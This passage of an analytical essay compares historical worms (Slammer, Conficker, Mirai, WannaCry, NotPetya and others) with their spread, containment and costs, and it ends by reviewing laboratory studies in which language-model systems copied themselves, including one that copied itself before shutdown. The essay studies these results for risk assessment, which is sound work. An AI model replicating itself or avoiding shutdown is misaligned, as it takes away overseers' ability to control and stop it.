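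Slammer's doubling time is uncertain. Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy infected about seven new machines a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds, and treated that interval as the doubling time. But new copies start infecting machines at once, so the growth compounds, and seven new infections per copy per minute gives a doubling time of about 5.9 seconds. Their other measurements imply a longer doubling time. Each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second in the early phase, and if 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, about one attempt in 57,000 would succeed. That gives about ten seconds, or somewhat less if there were more vulnerable machines than the researchers could count. A range of six to ten seconds is therefore safer than a single figure, and even at ten seconds the worm spread far too fast for people to respond.

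Slammer did not keep growing at its initial pace. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a worm that started on one machine would reach 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Slammer took several times as long to reach most of its victims because its copies competed for network capacity, and their traffic filled the connections they needed. If 75,000 machines shared 55 million attempts a second, each made about 730, less than a fifth of the early average. This limit on the number of attempts differs from saturation, in which attempts land on machines that already have a copy. The exact course of the slowdown is uncertain because the researchers' best data set has a gap that begins two minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

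Slammer spread roughly 260 times as fast as Code Red, a 2001 worm, but probably infected fewer machines. Code Red had a doubling time of about 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. The number of vulnerable machines limited Slammer's outbreak.

### Responding after the spread was over

Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, but even the earliest blocking began long after the worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that the blocking relieved the network but did not limit the number of infections. Anyone who noticed the first signs immediately would have had only a few minutes to work out what was happening and warn tens of thousands of owners. More than 40 per cent of the infected machines were in the United States, where it was the middle of the night.

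The Morris worm also spread faster than people could respond, although its doubling time was probably several hundred times longer than Slammer's. People in 1988 failed to contain it in time because they noticed it late and had no organised way to warn one another, and better preparation might have saved many machines. No realistic improvement in human reaction could have done the same against Slammer. Moore and colleagues argued that defences against worms this fast would have to be automatic. Installing the patch that Microsoft had released the previous summer also protected a machine, however fast the worm spread.

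The disruption reached well beyond the infected machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) mentions cancelled flights, interference with elections and failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network. In Bellevue, Washington, the data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service failed. Some later accounts say the emergency telephone lines failed, but the article does not report this. Its information about the cash machines and the 911 terminals came from press reports, and it does not give the number of flights or say how long any of the failures lasted. There is less reason to doubt the cause. Infected machines sent so much traffic that they cut off their own sites or crashed network equipment, although most of the companies that run the internet's main long-distance links appear to have remained stable.

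These effects show why a worm should not be judged only by what its author programmed it to do. Slammer had no instructions to interfere with a bank or an emergency service, but it affected them because its traffic overloaded networks they depended on. Similarly, the Morris worm disabled computers that its author had apparently meant to leave working.

Removing Slammer was much easier than preventing its spread. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said it was "pretty easy to get it out of the system". Owners could restart the machine, install the patch or block the traffic. Every copy was the same, so a remedy that worked on one worked on all. Owners did not need the author's help to remove the worm, and investigators never identified the author or found the first infected machine.

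Cleanup was also easy in large part because neither worm carried a destructive payload. Restarting a computer removed either worm and left the owner's files intact. If the worm had destroyed those files, the owner could have removed it just as quickly but would still have faced weeks of work, or permanent loss if there was no backup.

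## Conficker, Mirai and Shai-Hulud: persistence, and adaptation by people

The Morris worm and Slammer each spread in a single version, and computer owners who knew about them could remove them easily. Conficker (2008), Mirai (2016) and Shai-Hulud (2025) lasted for months or years and appeared in successive versions. Their histories help show whether they adapted by themselves or changed only because people revised them.

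### Conficker and its working group

Conficker infected computers running Microsoft Windows. Four weeks before the worm appeared on 21 November 2008, Microsoft had released a patch that prevented infection, but a security firm estimated the following January that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), put the total at about 10 million infected machines, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer reached. Other estimates of the peak range from 5 million to 15 million. Researchers could count only the internet addresses that infected machines used, and many machines change address often. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports 223 million different addresses in the logs for 2009.

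The infected machines formed a botnet, a large set of machines that can be commanded together. Each day they looked for new instructions at a different list of website addresses. Defenders had to block every address on the list, because the worm's author needed to control only one.

In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that run the internet's naming system formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. Its members were volunteers, and it had no official sponsor. The fullest account of its work, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), draws on interviews with 15 members, and core members reviewed the draft. The report is frank, but it is largely a self-assessment.

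At first the group had to block 250 addresses a day. It went public on 12 February, and within days researchers found a new version of Conficker that partly countered the blocking. About two weeks later they found a major rewrite, which would use 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. Registries in more than 100 countries managed these addresses, and the group had less than three weeks to win their cooperation, which it largely did. 1 April passed without incident, though the press had predicted trouble.

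In March the group failed to register three addresses, mainly through human error, and the author moved nearly a million machines to the rewritten version. That version could also receive updates by a route that the blocking did not affect. In April the author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. The author removed the program in May and is not known to have done anything with Conficker since.

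Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the fake software, for $50 to $100 each, and that in 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the $72 million ring behind it. However, *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) calls the campaign "low-yield". Both could be right if the ring made most of its sales outside that campaign.

Members of the working group considered their greatest success to be preventing the author from controlling the botnet. They did prevent this on the millions of machines that still had the earlier versions, but the author regained control of nearly a million others and chose to use them for petty fraud.

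Nobody used Conficker for a major attack. Halstead and Righetti attribute this to fear of criminal repercussions. The Rendon Group treats that as one of several possible explanations, including that the author was waiting for a buyer. Nobody had publicly identified the author then, so these were guesses. The Rendon Group also observed that the author did not seem to have tried very hard, and some members thought a determined author would have found another gap in the blocking. The absence of a major attack is therefore only weak evidence that the group could have prevented one.

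### The infections that remained

The group called its inability to clean the infected machines its biggest failure. Some members described this part of the work as an "absolute failure", and one thought it had been impossible from the start. At least five million machines were still infected when The Rendon Group finished its report in 2010. When the report came out in January 2011, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) described the worm as "headless" but still present on computers.

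Conficker also kept spreading. In May 2009, the security company Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that owners had already cleaned. If about five million machines were infected at the time and that total was roughly stable, owners must have been cleaning or retiring about 1 per cent of them each day while the worm infected about the same number.

Asghari and colleagues used records of infected machines that contacted the blocked addresses to follow the decline until September 2014, when nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country, the number fell by 37 per cent a year, halving about every year and a half. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it could infect, so its victims were less likely than other people to upgrade their computers.

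Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to help people clean infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect on Conficker. The rate of unlicensed software use and a country's general level of computer development mattered more, together explaining 78 per cent of the variation in infection peaks. Other things being equal, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

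Asghari told a reporter that the remaining victims "might remain infected forever", according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*. Bekker estimated that as many as 500,000 machines still had the worm in 2019.

### Is a dormant infection a loss of control?

Any informed owner could remove Conficker from a computer, although nobody could remove it from the whole internet. People did stop the worm, but it took years for the number of copies to fall and stay down. The delay did little damage because the copies did almost nothing in the meantime. Owners could reverse most of the effects by cleaning or replacing their machines, but this did not undo the losses of people who had bought the fake antivirus software.

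On these facts Conficker was not a loss of control, although it would count as one under Dubber and Lazar's stricter standard.

The more serious worry is that the worm stayed dormant only because unpaid volunteers kept working to contain it and its author did not persist. The group had to block tens of thousands of addresses every day with almost no errors. Its members reported burnout, and some national registries said they would stop helping with the rewritten version. If the group had given up while the author was still interested, the author could have regained control of millions of machines.

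A dormant infection can also be a sign that a machine has other malware. Asghari and colleagues found that up to 15 per cent of the IP addresses in the records of GameoverZeus, a later botnet, also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap was 6 per cent when they compared the records day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses. Some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it was no longer dangerous, but infected machines were still open to other attackers.

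### Mirai and the release of its code

The Mirai worm infected small internet-connected devices, and most of those that researchers could identify were home routers and cameras. Within weeks, its operators were using the devices to send so much traffic to a target that other people could not reach it. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) studied Mirai over seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections.

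*Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, by Bursztein, a member of the research team, reports that Mirai became active on 1 August 2016, doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours and infected more than 65,000 devices on the first day. A worm that started on one device and kept doubling at that rate would reach 65,000 in about 20 hours, so Mirai can hardly have slowed down on its first day. It then took weeks to complete the little over three doublings that brought it to its peak, as would be expected if it was running out of vulnerable devices.

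In September, Mirai's operators attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. The traffic was so heavy that the company protecting the site withdrew its help. On 30 September, the presumed author published the source code and announced his retirement, and other people began to run their own botnets.

Three weeks later, on 21 October, one of these botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name. Many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other popular sites. Bursztein and the other researchers found that the botnet's other targets all had to do with gaming, and concluded that the famous sites were collateral damage in a feud between gamers. The press had described the attack as an attempt to take down the internet. The botnet was the largest that the researchers identified, and it shared no servers with the original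 one.

The researchers found 33 separate sets of servers controlling versions of Mirai. Few of these botnets grew large enough to take down a major website. One attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, 616 times, and the botnet's operator later confessed that a competitor had paid him $10,000 to do so. In November 2016, a version of Mirai that he made knocked about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. He told a German court that he had wanted only to control the routers quietly, not to stop them from working. As with the Morris worm, a programming error did more visible damage than the author had intended.

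Krebs spent hundreds of hours tracing the original author and in January 2017 named Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University. Jha and two others pleaded guilty to charges that included work on Mirai. The man responsible for the Deutsche Telekom outage also pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence.

The arrests ended these people's part in the outbreak, but the code was already public and anyone could still copy it. Researchers have since tracked how Mirai's variants evolved over six years. Mirai is still a poor example of a program that nobody could control, because although its victims could not stop it, each botnet had an operator who chose the targets and could call off an attack. The clearest exception is the Deutsche Telekom outage, which an operator caused by mistake.

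### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Shai-Hulud spread through software packages, which are ready-made code that developers build into their own programs. The packages were on npm, the largest registry for JavaScript. An infected package may reach many computers or almost none, so the number of infected packages cannot be compared directly with the number of machines that Conficker or Mirai infected.

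A security company disclosed the first wave of Shai-Hulud on 15 September 2025. On 23 September, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, put the total at more than 500 compromised packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). On 29 September, the CERT Coordination Center, the emergency team founded after the Morris worm, also gave a figure of more than 500 in *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). It added that the number was still rising and included packages published by the security company CrowdStrike.

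npm responded by setting a deadline after which it would cancel old access tokens, the digital keys that let developers publish packages. According to *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the second wave came before that deadline, and Microsoft observed its files between 24 November and 1 December. WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government, describes a destructive program that appeared to be an evolved version of Shai-Hulud. The security site BeyondMachines puts the number of affected packages in the hundreds, including some from the software companies Zapier and Postman.

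The worm's main harm was the theft of passwords and other secrets. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that the security company Wiz found that the second wave had exposed about 400,000 secrets in some 30,000 online code repositories. More than 60 per cent of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December. Deleting an infected package does not undo this harm, because whoever has the stolen secrets can keep using them until the owners cancel them.

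Some victims also had trouble getting rid of the worm. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that some clients of Sygnia, a company that helps organisations recover from attacks, used their own infected packages internally, so a newly rebuilt system could start the infection again elsewhere. Sygnia advises such companies to rebuild from sources they know to be clean.

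Shai-Hulud had several successors in 2026. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) lists waves called Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign called ChainDrop and an attack involving Tensorlake. ChainDrop, which became public in August, hit more than 400 packages according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher figure on the same day. Eleven days later, Antipov (2026) counted 444 in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, which suggests that the lower figure is closer. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline measure how popular the packages were, not how many computers ChainDrop infected.

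Shai-Hulud itself reappeared in four package releases in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that researchers had already documented the version involved. The worm's return therefore required no adaptation.

### Who did the adapting

Conficker provides the clearest evidence that people did the adapting. Its author released five versions, roughly two to seven weeks apart, and several were responses to something that defenders or others had just done. For example, the first version spread less well after an outside service it relied on moved, and the second version did not need that service. Each of these changes reached infected machines as an update from the author. Millions of copies that the author could no longer update did not get around the blocking in the years that followed.

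Many people modified Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues describe its variants as evolving and competing for the same devices. As in natural selection, variants inherited earlier code and some spread much further than others, but programmers supplied the variation. This fits Boudry's comparison with dog breeders, but it also supports the objection from Müller and colleagues, since arresting one programmer did not stop the others.

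The evidence for Shai-Hulud is less direct. IntelFusions reports that the campaign has kept changing since it began, but this does not show who made the changes. The timing suggests people did. The changes came in separate waves, the second about ten weeks after the first, whereas a program that adapted by itself would probably have changed while it was spreading. The return of an old version in September 2026 also looks more like somebody reusing code than a program that had been learning for a year.

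A better test is to see what a worm does after its creators have gone. One example is Mozi, a botnet of routers and similar devices that appeared in 2019. In late 2023, somebody sent the infected devices an update that removed the worm. The update may have come from Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, and many people thought it had ended the botnet. But Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, monitored the botnet for ten months in 2025 and found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

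Mozi had survived but had stopped changing. Mohammed and colleagues analysed 347 copies and found five versions, with no new ones appearing during the study. The instructions passed between devices did not change either. Infections lasted about two days on average, with a median of less than 11 hours, so Mozi needed several thousand new ones a day to stay the same size. These came from devices with old, unpatched vulnerabilities.

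In September 2025 the number of Mozi infections in Pakistan rose sharply. On one provider's network, the number of infected addresses the researchers saw went from 4 to 1,014. They think it more likely that people had connected old, vulnerable devices to the network than that Mozi had gained a new capability.

Mozi comes closer than Conficker to what the argument from spread predicts, because its number of infected machines held steady without any help from its authors. But that number was small, and Mozi faced little organised opposition after 2023. Its survival shows that a worm can persist without learning if people keep putting vulnerable machines online, so persistence alone is not evidence that a program has adapted.

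## WannaCry and NotPetya: the costliest worms and what limited them

In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, whereas the Morris worm and Slammer had left their victims' files intact. Halstead and Righetti think the 2017 worms may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Both relied on attack code that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and used for espionage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the code and published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the weaknesses it exploited.

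### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. Its best-documented victim is England's National Health Service (NHS), and much of this timeline comes from the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending auditor:

- 12 May 2017, morning: WannaCry began to spread.
- 4 p.m.: NHS England declared a major incident.
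- 6:45 p.m.: NHS England took over coordination of the response.
- That evening: a security researcher activated a kill switch, about seven hours after the attack began.
- 16 May: two hospitals were still sending emergency patients elsewhere, down from five.
- 19 May: the week of disruption to NHS services ended.
- December 2017: the White House blamed North Korea, as ABC7 News' *DOJ announces charges against North Korean hacker for Sony, Wannacry cyber attacks* recalls.
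- 2018: US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over his alleged part in the conspiracy behind the worm. The charges remain accusations.

According to Halstead and Righetti, WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in its first seven hours. They also cite a doubling time of about 1.2 hours, which cannot describe the whole outbreak. A worm that started on one machine and doubled at that rate would have reached fewer than 60 machines in seven hours. WannaCry must have spread much faster at first, or started on thousands of machines at once. It had victims in more than 150 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 announcement of the charges against Park.

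WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported no infections but were still disrupted, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution when central advice came too late. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was more than 19,000. Many trusts could not email the national bodies that were meant to help them, so staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. In 1988, the Morris worm had also disrupted the email that people needed to respond to it.

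The researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry by registering an internet address for a small fee, which triggered the worm's kill switch. Halstead and Righetti call the kill switch accidental, and nobody outside the group that made the worm knows why it was there. Hutchins has suggested that the worm got out before its makers had finished it. The kill switch prevented WannaCry from encrypting files on most of the machines it reached afterwards, but did not remove the worm from any computer.

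One person therefore stopped most of the damage within a day, without help from the worm's makers. We can infer little from this about how well defenders could have coped otherwise, because the means of stopping the worm came from the attackers' own code. Defenders could also have installed Microsoft's patch. The NHS's technology body had sent alerts about it in March and April, but could not order trusts to act. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

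### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared less than seven weeks later:

- 27 June 2017: the worm struck Ukraine and quickly spread to companies in other countries.
- 15 February 2018: the British government blamed the Russian military, and the White House did the same within hours, calling it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Russia denied responsibility.
- 15 October 2020: a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Four of them allegedly developed parts of NotPetya.

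NotPetya displayed a ransom message, but victims who paid could not have recovered their files, so its purpose was almost certainly destruction. The security company ESET placed 80 per cent of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). A Ukrainian official claimed that the worm had wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. The usual estimate of about 670,000 infections worldwide is weakly supported because it starts from a figure of 500,000 for Ukraine, which one anonymous expert inferred from the companies he had helped.

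Many foreign companies had offices in Ukraine, and the worm spread from there to the rest of their networks. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and ports closed in several parts of the world. CNN (2018) lists the advertising group WPP, the food company Mondelez and the drugmaker Merck among the other victims. Three organisations together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*. One was Heritage Valley, a healthcare provider in Pennsylvania with two hospitals. It could not use critical systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week, or administrative systems for almost a month.

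Nobody found a kill switch for NotPetya. Its makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, and in practice it could reach only organisations with some connection to the country. It seems to have stopped mainly because it ran out of such organisations. The owners of infected systems then had to rebuild them.

The design failed to keep the damage inside Ukraine because company networks cross borders. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes the worm as spreading "uncontrolled" to dozens of unrelated companies. It also hit Russian companies. Halstead and Righetti think a substantial part of the economic damage may have been accidental. If so, NotPetya's creators lost control of it on the day they released it, although they had written it for one purpose and had the resources of a state. The worm also destroyed some victims'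 data permanently. But it stopped spreading on its own, and Heritage Valley was working normally again within weeks. NotPetya therefore supports the argument from spread's claim about the scale of the harm more than its claim about permanence.

### What the two worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya estimate is better supported. It rests mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared those companies' customers with similar businesses and found that the customers had lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

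That total could be too high, because a sale that one company loses may go to a rival or happen later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm had cost the country 0.5 per cent of its annual output, which gave a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. They give this estimate less weight, since nobody can check the minister's figure and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

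There was no comparable study of WannaCry. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $4 billion, but WannaCry did less damage to each machine. The lower figure of $1 billion comes from scaling up an estimate that the attack cost English hospitals £6 million. Halstead and Righetti say they have little confidence in it, and with good reason, because the UK health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, about 15 times as much.

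By these estimates, NotPetya's damage was well above Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control, while WannaCry's may have been above or below it. The WannaCry attackers received only about $250,000 in ransoms.

Halstead and Righetti also estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done on the order of $100 billion in damage in 2017. Their methods give very different figures: $25 billion based only on the price of replacing destroyed computers, $408 billion based on the finance minister's claim, and trillions from simply extending WannaCry's growth. Hypothetical scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

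The highest figures are the least credible. They depend on assuming that an outbreak keeps growing at the same rate, although saturation and repairs would slow it. They also depend on assuming that damage rises in proportion to infections, but a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close, so losing the rest adds less. Halstead and Righetti allow for such effects and settle on $100 billion by judgement. Several of their methods depend on the same uncertain figures for the original attacks. They add that the same worms might do less damage today because security has improved. $100 billion was about 0.1 per cent of the world's economic output in 2017. Damage on that scale would be a disaster, but it would not be permanent in the way that strict loss of control requires.

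### GovAI's risk model

These estimates were meant to show how much AI might add to the danger. Halstead and Righetti focus on what they call elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a weakness in software. An elite one needs no action by the user, gains high privileges on the machine and works against more than ten million systems. The NSA's code met all three conditions.

Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate the probability that its members can launch a data-damaging worm and the probability that at least one of them would want to. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class in a year. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

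P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and the expected damage is P multiplied by the damage that one attack would do. If P were 20 per cent and an attack would cost $10 billion, for instance, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. These are the median answers for a single year without further progress in AI:

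| Class of attacker | Willing to attack: authors / experts / forecasters | Able to develop elite exploits: authors / experts / forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
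| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

The people most likely to want to release such a worm are the least able to make one. Halstead and Righetti fear that AI would remove this protection by enabling many more people to make one.

The three groups disagree sharply about willingness, and the model's results are sensitive to this. Multiplying each group's median answers, including those for the other work involved in making a worm, gives an annual chance of attack of about 4 per cent for Halstead and Righetti, 26 per cent for the forecasters and 38 per cent for the experts. Halstead and Righetti know of no major worm attack from 2018 to 2023. The probability of six years without an attack would have been about 6 per cent if the annual chance were 38 per cent, and 77 per cent if it were 4 per cent. The record therefore fits Halstead and Righetti's lower estimate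 better, although the answers concern a later period and only four experts answered.

The survey's respondents then considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume that developers had released the models openly and without safeguards. In that scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

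The sample was small. Of the 33 people invited, 21 took part in the first wave in summer 2025, eight of them experts. The second wave, the following winter, had 17 respondents. Only the first wave included the question about $10 billion attacks, so the threefold rise rests on at most 21 people. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Nobody can score answers about a hypothetical scenario, so respondents also had no track record on such questions to guide them.

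The model also assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability. Taken literally, this turns "a quarter of professional hackers can do it" into a one-in-four chance that all of them can and a three-in-four chance that none can. The survey respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 professional hackers, so a quarter would be thousands of people, and the model probably understates the chance that one of them would attack. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately. The formula also treats the classes as independent, but in 2017 a single leak helped two states within three months.

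The survey's median expert expected AI to provide this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors, and Halstead and Righetti now say that the forecasts appear too late. They do not think Mythos has met their condition, because at the time of writing Anthropic had not released it publicly without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would meet it.

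### How scarce was the attack code?

Halstead and Righetti argue that elite exploits are the main obstacle to making a destructive worm. WannaCry came four weeks after the leak and NotPetya less than eleven weeks after, but nobody had launched a comparable attack in the eight years before the leak. Brokers who supply governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, and they would be unlikely to pay that much if such code were easy to write. Even if North Korea or Russia already had such exploits, they had apparently preferred to save them for espionage.

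However, having the code was not enough to cause damage on WannaCry's scale. Tens of thousands of hackers could have downloaded the code in April 2017, and by the survey's estimates some would gladly have launched a destructive worm, but none did that much damage before most owners had installed the patch. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak, but it carried no destructive payload and its developer shut it down within weeks.

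Estimates of the work involved are too wide to show how much harder the exploit was to develop than the rest of the worm. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the exploit. Halstead and Righetti assume that between one and five people took part, which gives roughly 12 to 60 person-months. On similar assumptions, they estimate that WannaCry itself took 3 to 25 person-months. The exploit could therefore have taken anywhere from less work than the worm to 20 times as much.

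### Stored intelligence

WannaCry and NotPetya needed human skill as well as fast copying to make up for their limited ability. The worms could not solve problems or learn. They got into well-defended computers because some of the world's most skilled specialists had already found a way in, which every copy could reuse. In the growth formula, the specialists' work raised p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and copying then multiplied the number of attempts.

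Two properties of stored intelligence help explain what happened in 2017. Reusing it takes almost no effort, so people who may not have been able to write the code could still do enormous damage with it. It also does not update itself. Once an owner had closed the weakness that WannaCry exploited, the worm had no other way into that machine, and none of its copies could look for one.

But many worms spread widely without code of this quality, which seems to contradict the argument. Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti list, 12 did not use an elite exploit. The most striking is ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, more than 200 times as many as WannaCry, and corrupted documents on them. By one estimate, it took one person about two weeks to write. If a worm that required so little skill can infect so many machines, copying would seem to matter far more than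 the intelligence behind the worm.

ILOVEYOU was an email worm, like most on the list. It relied on people opening what it sent them, so its author did not have to create another way in. Code Red and Slammer needed no action by users, but they spread when far fewer people kept their software up to date. After Microsoft changed the default update settings in 2004, the share of Windows XP users with current software rose from 5 to 90 per cent. Email filters improved at about the same time. Worms by less skilled authors then largely disappeared from the list.

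Worms did not disappear everywhere, however. At its peak, Mirai was on more than twice as many machines as WannaCry reached in its first seven hours, and it did not need an exploit leaked from an intelligence agency. Mozi was still spreading through old weaknesses in routers and similar devices in 2025. The need for elite exploits may be the main obstacle to worms on well-maintained computers, but worms can spread without them on machines that nobody updates. Halstead and Righetti leave open whether a worm needs elite exploits to do severe economic harm.

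The stored-intelligence argument is therefore too strong if it means that only exceptional skill can produce a large outbreak. The skill required depends on how well people defend the targeted machines, and in 2000 very little was enough. A weaker version of the argument fits all these cases, because none of the worms found a new way in by itself after its release. Someone outside the worm had to provide the way in, whether an NSA analyst, a trusting user or an owner who never installed updates.

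A narrow learner would differ from these worms in this respect, but GovAI's model does not cover such a program. Halstead and Righetti considered AI as a tool for people who write worms and excluded programs that can change their own code once released.

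## Language-model worms and replication tests in the laboratory

The evidence about worms that work out for themselves how to get into each machine comes from laboratory tests of whether language models can copy themselves. In June 2026 a team in Toronto published results from running a complete worm of this kind on a sealed network.

In all these tests, the model worked inside a harness, the human-written software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Most tests used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded a model, the company that released it can't cut off their access, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

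### The "red line" claim

Several international statements on AI safety list self-replication as a red line for AI systems. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two systems had already crossed it. They told a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and another built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to replicate themselves. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy. The Llama system succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen system in 9 of 10. OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest risk level for self-replication.

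With only ten trials per model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from 24 to 76 per cent for Llama and from 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen. Both are far from zero, so the models were able to replicate themselves. But the paper's warning that such systems could "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings" goes much further than these results.

Readers on the EA Forum, a discussion site, disputed this in a thread also titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. One called the task "just another programming task that is not especially difficult". Another pointed out that ordinary computer viruses have long copied themselves without becoming a major threat to humanity. That reader thought it would matter more whether a system could get round serious attempts to patch it out and gain new abilities after copying, neither of which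 the study tested. The researchers had earlier seen a copy start on a second computer, but for safety they ran the repeat trials, which were the ones they counted, on one isolated machine. In another demonstration, a system copied itself before shutting down, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to do so.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a longer critique on the forum LessWrong, also calls the task rather trivial because it took about 30 steps of a kind that language models do well. It adds that the systems fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication, which requires an AI to earn money and buy computing power. It still accepts that the researchers plausibly showed a real capability, which seems the fairest reading.

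The Fudan team's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, answered part of the criticism. The team asked each of 32 models, ten times, to set up a copy of itself on a separate virtual machine that it was allowed to use. Eleven models succeeded at least once. One of them had only about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in 3 of 10 trials.

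All the models used the same harness, so the results show how much the choice of model mattered. Success rates rose with general ability, with a correlation of about 0.69, and no model that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. This counts somewhat against the idea that many copies can make up for low ability, although ten attempts are too few to rule out rare successes. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten in a row.

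The second study also argues that the AI companies got reassuring results because their tests drew out too little of what their models could do. That is plausible, since much weaker models succeeded in the Fudan team's harness. But the companies tested their models on a range of separate tasks related to replication, so the two sets of tests did not measure quite the same thing.

### RepliBench and its component tasks

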